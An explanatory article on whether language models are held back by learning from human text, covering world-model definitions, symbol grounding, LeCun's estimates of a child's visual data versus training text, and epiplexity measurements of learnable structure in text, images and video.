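# Are language models limited by learning from human text rather than from perception and action?

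## What the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and people wrote most of the text it learns from. Children and animals learn by looking, listening, touching things, moving about and experiencing the consequences. AI researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think that learning from human writing leaves the models with a poor grasp of how the world works. Others answer that writing contains most of the important structure, and that a model that has learned it is well placed to learn the rest from experience.

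### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces this procedure to the mathematician Andrei Markov and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon proposed predicting text one character at a time, using a table of how often each character followed the ones before it.

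Given the words "The cup slid off the edge of the table and", a model might assign "fell" a probability of 0.5, "smashed" 0.3 and "sang" almost nothing (the figures are invented). If the next word in the original text is "fell", the model's error is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. If the model had given "fell" a probability of only 0.01, the error would have been about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average of −ln p(next token | text so far) across the whole body of text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the most basic and widely used form of self-supervised learning.

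On the training text itself, the best possible prediction comes from counting. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the probability of a token after a string as the number of times the string occurs with that token after it, divided by the number of times the string occurs at all. Counting works for "the cup", which is common. But most long strings occur once or never, so to predict new text well, a model has to learn regularities that hold across many texts, for example that unsupported cups fall and that china breaks. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far such regularities extend.

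This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Developers then usually train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and gets a reward based on the result. The reward is called verifiable when a program can check the result, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs.

A child in a high chair encounters the falling cup differently. The child pushes it over, hears the crash, sees the puddle and a parent's reaction, and can then push harder or knock down a spoon. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that life consists of such a stream of sensation, action and reward, and that nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its eyes or wave its hands. Patel objected that children copy adults all the time, first their sounds and later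 their skills. Sutton accepted that culture spreads this way but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Embodied perceptual learning is learning from a sensory stream that the learner's own movements help to shape. It differs from pretraining in that the data are light, sound and touch instead of tokens, and the learner influences which data it receives next. Either difference can occur without the other. For example, a camera on a shelf provides sensory data without any action, and a program can act without having senses by running its own code and reading the error messages.

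### Pretraining as imitation

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner practises predicting what the expert did in each of a list of recorded situations. For a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the action a steering angle.

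Pretraining has the same form as behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is everyone who wrote the training text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic error described above is equivalent to the standard next-token objective.

That equivalence concerns the objective and leaves open what a model must learn to do well at it. A driving record of this kind contains images and steering angles, whereas a library contains laboratory reports, repair manuals and accounts of the consequences of foolish actions. A model predicting the last line of a laboratory report would benefit from being able to predict the experiment's result. Patel and Sutton disagreed on this point. Patel described next-token prediction as predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise. Sutton held that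 the next token is only what the model ought to say and gives it no information about how the world will respond. Patel's description fits pretraining, when the model observes the token, and Sutton's fits later use, when producing the token is the model's action.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Much of the argument involves the term "world model", which in its broadest use means an internal representation of how things are and how they change. To say that a network has a world model, some researchers require only that it represent the present state of things, while others require that it predict what follows an action.

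Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a precise version of the more modest requirement. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The living room is the world, w. The camera turns it into data, α(w), and the first layers of the network turn the data into internal activity, f₁(α(w)). Now take a simplified description of the room, φ(w), such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers that description from the activity:

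φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The function g is a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a network's activity. It has to be simple, since a complicated probe could compute the floor plan itself, and its success would not show that the network represents the plan. The world model counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read the same description from the raw data. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work.

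For LeCun those effects are the whole point. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, defined an action-conditioned world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome. The prediction is abstract and need not cover every detail. Its use, as Brown University (2026) reported from the lecture, is planning: a system can try out actions on the model before it carries any of them out. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey*, write the same idea as a probability:

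p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The model takes the state s and the action a at time t and gives the probability of each next state, next observation o and reward r. Li and colleagues' definition includes nothing that corresponds to the action.

A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A probe might find the cup's position in a network that cannot compute what a nudge would do. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a look-up table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but they see no use in saying the table has a model of the game.

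Some well-known disagreements shrink once the meanings are separated. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes LeCun's 2022 suggestion that machines lag behind animals because animals learn world models, alongside a 2023 statement by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng that language models do build them. Ng cited Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can recover the state of the board from the network's activity. Both could be right, because Ng's evidence is about representing a state and LeCun's complaint is about predicting consequences. The exchange between Patel and Sutton is similar. Patel called language models the best world models anyone has built, and Sutton replied that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

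The confusion also makes research results hard to compare. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task, so the two kinds of progress cannot be compared. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the example of a video generator that produces very realistic futures but is still unreliable as a basis for control.

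Part of the dispute is about facts rather than words. Experiments can test whether a particular model can predict the result of an action that no text describes, whatever one calls the ability. Models can also represent the state of the world to different degrees. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak sense of "world model", which requires only that a probe can decode the state of the world, from a strong sense, which also requires the world model to be coherent, causally affect what the network does, and generalize to new situations.

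### Grounding

An older criticism is that a system given only words may be unable to know what they are about. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing or experience it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads to more unknown words. This is very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something close to it by relying on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and he took a purely symbolic program to be in that position. He proposed building meaning from the bottom up. The word "horse" would be connected to a detector that picks out horses from sensory input, and other words would get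 their meaning from descriptions made of such basic names.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution because they seemed a natural way to learn the detectors. Language models are neural networks, so the dictionary argument does not automatically apply to them, although the only input to a text-only model is symbols.

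The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) base their argument in *Climbing towards NLU* on the text that models learn from. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers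 to, but it still passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a forecast about behaviour. The forecast is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got the answer "You're not going to get away with this!" That evidence is now dated, since Van Duijn and colleagues report that current models can pass the Turing test. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that these models have had more than form to learn from, or that the test was not sensitive enough. The octopus also had only two people's messages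 to learn from, while a language model's training text includes a good deal about bears.

The claim about meaning does not depend on the forecast, and Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute it in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They deny that reference, the link from a word to an object, determines meaning. "Justice" refers to no object and a "perpetual motion machine" cannot exist, yet people understand both. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp because of how it relates to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to one another. A model can learn those relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as a theory of gravity can be learned from measurements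 of the moon's path because gravity produced the path. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, nobody can determine what a model means by its words from its training data alone, without examining its internal states.

They concede that the octopus lacks some of what people know, such as what a coconut looks like, and that acting and perceiving may give the richest understanding of language. Both sides thus agree that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but they disagree about how much of the meaning of "coconut" it is missing.

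### Five claims

Critics of learning from text tend to make several claims together. They need different evidence:

1. A child receives more data than a language model. LeCun calculates, for instance, that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model reads in training.
2. Sensory data hold more structure that a learner can actually extract. A count of bytes cannot show this, since an hour spent facing a blank wall also sends a great many bytes to the brain.
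3. Writing omits things a learner needs, either because everyone can see them and nobody bothers to write them down or because words convey them badly.
4. A system that learns by predicting people cannot become more capable than people.
5. A learner that only studies records, and never acts, misses something that no quantity of records can replace. This is Sutton's main objection.

A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. A network trained on millions of hours of video would get the bytes that LeCun counts and much that writers leave out, but it would never have acted on a physical object. If imitating people limits a model to human ability, then imitating films of surgeons should limit it just as imitating their textbooks would.

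The answers also depend on the system. Bender and Koller used the term "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings, which does not describe the leading models of 2026. Most are multimodal, meaning they take in images as well as text, and developers train them further by reinforcement learning. A claim about what writing omits applies most directly to a text-trained model, one pretrained only on text, and is somewhat weaker for a model that also takes in images. A claim about the lack of action may be true of a model just after pretraining but no longer true after the model has spent months practicing writing and running code.

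Van Duijn and colleagues think that models that receive images and sound and take actions weaken the premise of the octopus argument. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback from the world on the word "delete". But the feedback arrives mostly as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use the episode for further training. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting in this way alters a model's internal representations.

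## How much data a child and a language model receive

In 2024, LeCun said that a child receives about 50 times as much data through sight as a language model reads. Since 2025, he has used a version of this comparison in which the two amounts are almost equal.

### LeCun's two calculations

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, put a language model's training set at 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens of 2 bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A child, meanwhile, is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

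57,600,000 s × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is 58 times the model's, which LeCun rounded down to 50. When he repeated the lecture at Harvard two months later, he added that a child passes the model's total within 300 hours, or about four weeks at eleven waking hours a day.

By September 2025, LeCun had changed three of the inputs. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) assumed 30 trillion tokens, 3 bytes per token and only 1 byte a second per nerve fibre. He presented the same inputs at Brown University in April 2026.

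| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training set | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes through the eyes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's total divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |

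The ratio of the child's data to the model's fell by a factor of 45, mainly because LeCun lowered his estimate of the data rate per optic nerve fibre by a factor of 10. Larger training sets account for a factor of 3, and counting more bytes per token accounts for a factor of 1.5.

The child's remaining lead depends on how many bytes one counts per token. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 essay, counts 2 bytes per token for the training text of the language model Llama 65B, which is enough to number 65,536 different tokens. Spelled out in letters, an English token averages about four characters, or 4 bytes. At that size, 30 trillion tokens come to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the child receives.

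LeCun's reasoning has changed along with the numbers. In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he inferred from the size of the gap that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and interacting with it. In a 2026 talk at ETH Zurich, he instead emphasized that a child takes in as much data in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years. That comparison depends on how slowly people read, which doesn't limit a language model, since it gets through its training text in weeks or months.

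The child does have one lasting advantage, which is that visual data keeps arriving after age four. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun described the 10¹⁴ bytes as all the text on the internet. If so, the amount of text has little room to grow, whereas a 20-year-old who has been awake for eleven hours a day has received about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. But this is an argument against relying on text, and machines can also be trained on video. By LeCun's estimate, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes.

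### How fast the senses deliver data

The comparison depends heavily on how much data an optic nerve carries. Xie and Alanwar (2026) review the published estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. For one of these, Koch and colleagues recorded from seven types of guinea pig ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and estimated that the animal's retina sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so they scaled the figure up to roughly 10 million bits a second, which they compared to an Ethernet connection.

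That is about 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, per fibre per second. LeCun's current figure of 1 byte is close to this, but his earlier figure of 10 bytes was eight times higher. At Koch and colleagues' rate, the child receives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes by age four. The amount of distinct information may well be smaller, since the two eyes see nearly the same scene and neighbouring cells may send some of the same information.

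A child would have to receive 12.5 million bits a second to match LeCun's 9 × 10¹³ bytes of text by age four. Koch and colleagues' rate gives 20 million bits a second for two eyes. Figures that Zimmermann published in the 1980s give a total of about 11 million: 10 million for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. Xie and Alanwar consider such estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude. The estimates therefore suggest that the child and the model receive roughly comparable amounts of data, but they are too imprecise to show which receives more. Vision makes up about nine-tenths of Zimmermann's total, so a child born blind would receive only about a tenth as much data as a sighted one.

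Other published rates lead to very different totals because they measure different things. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather a billion bits a second or more. The retina discards most of what its light receptors register before anything enters the optic nerve, so estimates made at the receptors are far higher than those made at the nerve. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* gives a still higher figure, 26 billion bits for a single glance with both eyes, because it treats each eye as a 576-megapixel camera. According to the essay, though, the brain uses only a small fraction of this.

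Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour has an output rate of about 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. A very fast typist might produce ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable.

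The table multiplies each rate by the same 57.6 million waking seconds.

| Source of the rate | What it measures | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister | Data gathered by all the senses | 10⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| LeCun, 2024 | Both optic nerves | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Koch and colleagues | Both retinas' output, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
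| LeCun, 2025 and 2026 | Both optic nerves | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zimmermann | All five senses | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Zheng and Meister | Choices that affect the outcome of a task | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ |

The lowest total, 72 megabytes, is about a hundred-millionth of the highest. It describes what people do rather than what they take in, so it should not be read as the amount a child learns from. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute it even as a measure of behaviour. They think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of a person's information. Jiang's example of a Rubik's cube illustrates the difference. The measure counts the few choices a second that a skilled solver makes about which face to turn, but it leaves out how the fingers find their positions, steady the grip and correct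 themselves by touch. LeCun's favourite examples of what machines cannot do, such as clearing a dinner table, involve much of this uncounted control.

For hearing, the amount of data depends even more clearly on where it is measured. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that an ear receives 705,600 bits a second at CD quality. Telephone systems compress sound to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits a second while keeping speech intelligible. The speech itself carries about 35 bits a second, and text about 18. Converting CD-quality sound to text therefore reduces the data by a factor of about 40,000. Much of the lost data doesn't help a listener follow the words, but the loss includes the speaker's tone of voice.

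### Counting words

A language model receives far more language than a child does. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two small children, gives a deliberately high estimate of about 105 million words heard by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. It suggests the true number is probably ten to a hundred times smaller. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person hears or reads 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, which they put at three to five orders of magnitude below the training data of a large language model. LeCun's current figure for training data, 30 trillion tokens or 20 trillion words, widens the gap to between 50,000 and 670,000 times.

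Even the high estimate of 105 million words is only half a gigabyte at LeCun's 3 bytes per token, less than 1/200,000 of the data he calculates that the eyes receive. Yet people learn a lot of language from this little data. Xie and Alanwar note that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, counting "run", "runs" and "ran" as one.

LeCun's side can attribute this to what the child has seen and touched. A child who already knows what cups are and how they behave may need to hear "cup" only a few times. But the word counts also fit the possibility that the child's brain is better at learning from small amounts of language, or begins life with more of the necessary structure in place.

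Researchers can remove the difference in quantity by training a model on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. If a model trained only on text learned grammar as well as a child does under that limit, sensory experience would not be needed to explain how the child learns grammar. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because the model lacks both a child's brain and a child's sensory experience, and either could account for the difference.

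### What evolution supplies

The byte counts leave out what a child inherits. Evolution shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, so some of what a four-year-old can do may depend little on the 10¹⁴ bytes. To that extent, LeCun's comparison overstates how much the child learned by looking.

For a child, evolution is closer to the choice of a network's architecture than to its pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each would fit into less than 800 megabytes, while a human brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Genes therefore cannot set the strength of each connection the way pretraining sets each weight in a network. They can specify reflexes, the overall wiring and the rules by which connections change.

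That choice can greatly reduce how much data a learner needs. A convolutional network is wired to treat nearby pixels as related and to look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. It usually learns to recognize pictures from far fewer examples than a network that connects every pixel to every unit, although neither has seen a picture before training.

Experiments with infants suggest that some basic physics comes from experience. In the ETH talk, LeCun described showing babies a toy car that appears to float after someone pushes it off a platform. A six-month-old barely pays attention, while a ten-month-old is visibly surprised. LeCun estimates that infants grasp gravity and inertia at about nine months. By then they have been awake for at most about 3,000 hours and have received some 2 × 10¹³ bytes through the eyes, at the rate LeCun now uses. The delay is consistent with learning,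 but also with a brain that matures on a fixed schedule. LeCun adds that most animals grasp these concepts sooner, which may mean that they inherit more of this knowledge.

The objection weakens the case for sensory data but doesn't show that text is enough. However, a language model also inherits something from evolution, because the people who wrote its training text had evolved brains and had already picked out the objects and events worth naming.

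### Redundancy

Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of what travels along the optic nerve repeats what came just before. In the ETH talk LeCun called this redundancy "a feature, not a bug", because self-supervised learning cannot work without it. The reasoning is sound. One part of the data can be predicted from another only if the two share information. Information theory defines the shared amount as

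I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is the average number of bits needed to record something in the most compact way. Suppose that two video frames take 1 megabyte each when stored separately but only 1.1 megabytes when stored together (the figures are invented). They share 0.9 megabytes, and a learner can use what they share to predict one from the other. Two lists of fair coin tosses share nothing, so studying one list is no help in predicting the other.

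The same example shows why redundancy does not justify counting raw bytes. The raw count for the two frames is 2 megabytes, although together they contain only 1.1 megabytes of information. LeCun said that a learner does not want too much redundancy, but his calculation does not distinguish a useful amount from an excessive one.

Text is redundant too. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* points out that people write about the same subjects repeatedly, and suggests that this repetition helps models learn what matters. A model's prediction error roughly indicates how far text can be compressed. If the average error is 2 nats per token, which is plausible for a good model, each token takes 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 bits, instead of the 24 bits LeCun assumes. His 9 × 10¹³ bytes of text become about 1.1 × 10¹³. A fair comparison would compress the child's data the same way, which would require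 an equally good predictor of optic nerve signals.

On his podcast, Lex Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so each byte of it may be worth more than a byte of vision. For example, Xie and Alanwar note that the word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. LeCun replied to Fridman that language only approximates what people perceive, and that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. Both points can be true. The word "car" can be so short partly because the listener already knows what cars look like.

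Even after compression, the number of bytes does not measure how much can be learned from them, because some are still noise. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. No system can predict the painting on the far wall or the texture of the carpet, and he favours JEPA partly because it can ignore such details. By his account, then, many of the bytes a child receives are useless for learning to predict the world. Text also contains details that no amount of study would make predictable, such as telephone numbers. Learning depends on how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from the data, which some researchers call epiplexity, and two streams of 10¹⁴ bytes can differ greatly in epiplexity.

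## How much of the data can be learned from

File size is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from data. An hour of television static, the black and white dots that change at random on an old set with no signal, takes up as much disk space as an hour of a wildlife film if neither is compressed. A viewer could learn how cheetahs hunt from the film, but would learn nothing from the static after the first few seconds.

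Shannon entropy, the average size of the most compact record, distinguishes the static from the film, but it ranks the static higher. Suppose the static has 1,000 dots, each black or white with equal probability. No dot helps predict the others, so every frame takes the full 1,000 bits to record. A frame of the film takes fewer, because neighbouring dots tend to match, and a blank screen takes almost none. A measure of what there is to learn should give the static and the blank screen low scores and the film a higher one.

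Entropy also leaves out how hard a pattern is to find. Encrypting a novel with a good cipher hardly changes its entropy, because a reader with unlimited time could try every key and recover the text. But the encrypted novel looks random to a reader with limited time. How much a learner can learn from data therefore depends partly on how much computation it can use.

### Structure and apparent randomness

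Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They consider descriptions of a data set that have two parts. One part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data. The other part is the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data, given those probabilities. Likely data need few extra bits and surprising data need many. A more elaborate program takes more bits to write down, but it may save more than that by predicting the data better. Finzi and colleagues choose the program P that gives the shortest total, considering only programs that finish within a time limit T:

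P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the data, and E is an average over the data the source might produce. The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The average number of extra bits, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy.

The best program for static treats every dot as a fair coin toss. This program is very short, and a longer one would save nothing, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is 1,000 bits a frame. Both are close to zero for a blank screen. For the film, a long program that captures edges, fur and the way animals move would be worth its length, because it would make the rest of the description much shorter.

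The time limit explains why a learner can get almost nothing from the encrypted novel. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. For a learner with limited time, this output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

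Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overstate what it had learned, since a huge network that has seen only three examples still has all its weights. They look instead at how far the network's error falls during training. The network meets each example Zᵢ once, and they record its error before it learns from that example. They then subtract the error that the final network, P_M, would make on the same example:

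epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Suppose a network's errors on four examples are 10, 6, 4 and 3 bits when it first processes them, and the final network's error is 3 bits on each. The estimate of what the network learned is then 7 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 bits. This is the difference between the 23 bits it took to record the examples as they arrived and the 12 bits it would take to record them with the final network.

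Static would give errors of 10, 10, 10 and 10, so the estimate would be zero. A blank screen might give 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate would stay at 10 bits however many more frames followed. Data score highly when the error keeps falling for a long time. Because the definition is based on the shortest total description, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and select the one that gives the shortest total within the compute limit.

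The subtraction is only a rule of thumb, since it does not produce a description from which someone could rebuild the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous method that does. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a student network trains only on samples it generates itself. At each step the student generates many samples, and the teacher picks one for it to learn from. Anyone who has the untrained student and the list of picks can repeat the training, so the list is a complete description of the trained student. Each pick takes very few bits to record when the teacher and student nearly agree, so the list grows mainly when the student has something to learn.

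Finzi and colleagues found that the simple estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one. The two estimates usually rank data sets in a similar order, though this is not guaranteed.

### Measurements on text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues used the rigorous method to compare 5 billion tokens from each of three sources: web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from the website Lichess, and computer-generated pictures from CIFAR-5M, each 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers removed the colour from the pictures and fed in the pixels row by row. Each token was one character of the text or chess games, or one pixel of a picture. Five billion tokens is a little under a billion words of text, or about 5 million pictures.

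The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the compute limit was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, followed by chess and then pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it, such as the exact shade of each pixel, was unpredictable to the networks. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three sources.

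Qiu and colleagues later added two controls, random strings and repeating strings. They trained networks on 5 billion tokens of each, and on the same amount of text and images. Text had the most learnable structure, images had a substantial amount, and both controls had very little. The method therefore correctly distinguishes learnable structure from both randomness and repetition. The two research teams overlap, so this result doesn't independently confirm the ranking.

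These experiments are small by the standards of 2026. To estimate what would happen at a larger scale, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In these laws the error depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

error = c + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

The constant c is the error that remains however large the model and data become. The other constants describe how quickly the error falls, and they differ between kinds of data. Language again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest for 10¹² tokens and a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which is about the compute used to train the language model Llama 3 70B.

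With unlimited computation, the estimate reduces to

epiplexity ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

The table shows, in gigabytes, what this formula and the matching one for time-bounded entropy give for a trillion tokens of each kind of data. Both formulas use the constants that Finzi and colleagues report.

| A trillion tokens of | Epiplexity (GB) | Time-bounded entropy (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 | 330 |
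| Images, as 32 × 32 codes | 1.7 | 600 |
| Images, as 16 × 16 codes | 1.7 | 770 |
| Video, as 16 frames of 16 × 16 codes | 0.9 | 210 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 | 420 |
| Images, as 16 × 16 pixels | 0.4 | 480 |
| Images, as 8 × 8 pixels | 0.2 | 570 |

Text has about six times the epiplexity of the best image data and twelve times that of video. These figures come from the simple estimate, so the true amounts are probably several times smaller. The constants for text come from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and those for images and video from Henighan and colleagues (2020). Researchers have since trained far larger models on far more video, and nobody has shown that the old curves still hold for them.

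The way a developer turns pictures into tokens greatly affects the epiplexity. For the rows labelled "codes", a separate network first learned a dictionary of typical image patches, then replaced each patch in a picture with the number of the closest entry. At 16 × 16, this raises the epiplexity about fourfold. Finzi and colleagues suggest that codes let the model focus on what a picture shows instead of the exact pixels. Part of the increase may come simply from covering more pictures, because each code stands for a whole patch and a trillion codes therefore cover many more pictures than a trillion pixels do. However, the figures leave out whatever the separate network learned when it built the dictionary.

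Video scores lower than still images of the same resolution on both measures, probably because successive frames are so similar. This qualifies LeCun's praise of redundancy, because once a model has learned that the next frame will look like the last one, it learns little from more frames like these.

### What the ranking means for the dispute

These results undermine any argument that infers how much can be learned from data simply by counting its bytes. If most of the bytes in a picture are unpredictable detail, a child who receives as many bytes as a language model may receive much less information that a similar learner could use. But the results compare equal numbers of tokens, and a text token is not equivalent to a pixel. By the formula above, 30 to 70 trillion image codes would have as much epiplexity as a trillion tokens of text. Video would need about 7,000 times as many tokens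 as text to have the same epiplexity.

Epiplexity also depends on the learner. Its definition covers every possible program, but the measurements used only transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained by a standard method. A transformer that receives a picture as a single line of pixels has to learn that each pixel is next to the one above it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures might give different values, but they doubt that the order would change where the gaps are large. An animal's visual system has much of this spatial structure built in, so its values could be quite different.

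The order in which data arrive also affects how much a network can learn from them. Finzi and colleagues wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder. At larger compute budgets, the networks extracted more structure from the games written with the final position first. If changing the order of a chess record changes its epiplexity, a single number for "images" or "video" cannot fully describe what those data contain.

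With more computation, a learner can usually find structure in some of the data that had looked random. A small network may be unable to predict a shadow that a larger one could infer from the position of the lamp. In principle, a program that simulated the laws of physics might describe natural data very briefly, but Finzi and colleagues think it would need more computation than any real learner could have. Extra computation seems to have limited benefit for images. In the table, over 99% of the information in images remains unpredictable even with unlimited compute, though this assumes that the same kind of model keeps improving at the same rate.

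Epiplexity also counts all structure equally, whatever its use. Text contains regularities of spelling, grammar and literary style as well as facts about falling cups, so it could have more epiplexity than video and still contain less of what a robot needs to clear a table. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video captures important information about the physical world that is difficult to put into words, and the epiplexity figures don't contradict this.

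Some evidence links epiplexity to usefulness. After further training, the chess networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which player was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. In another comparison, with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a method that favoured the text on which the error was falling fastest raised the estimated epiplexity and improved the model's results on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task.

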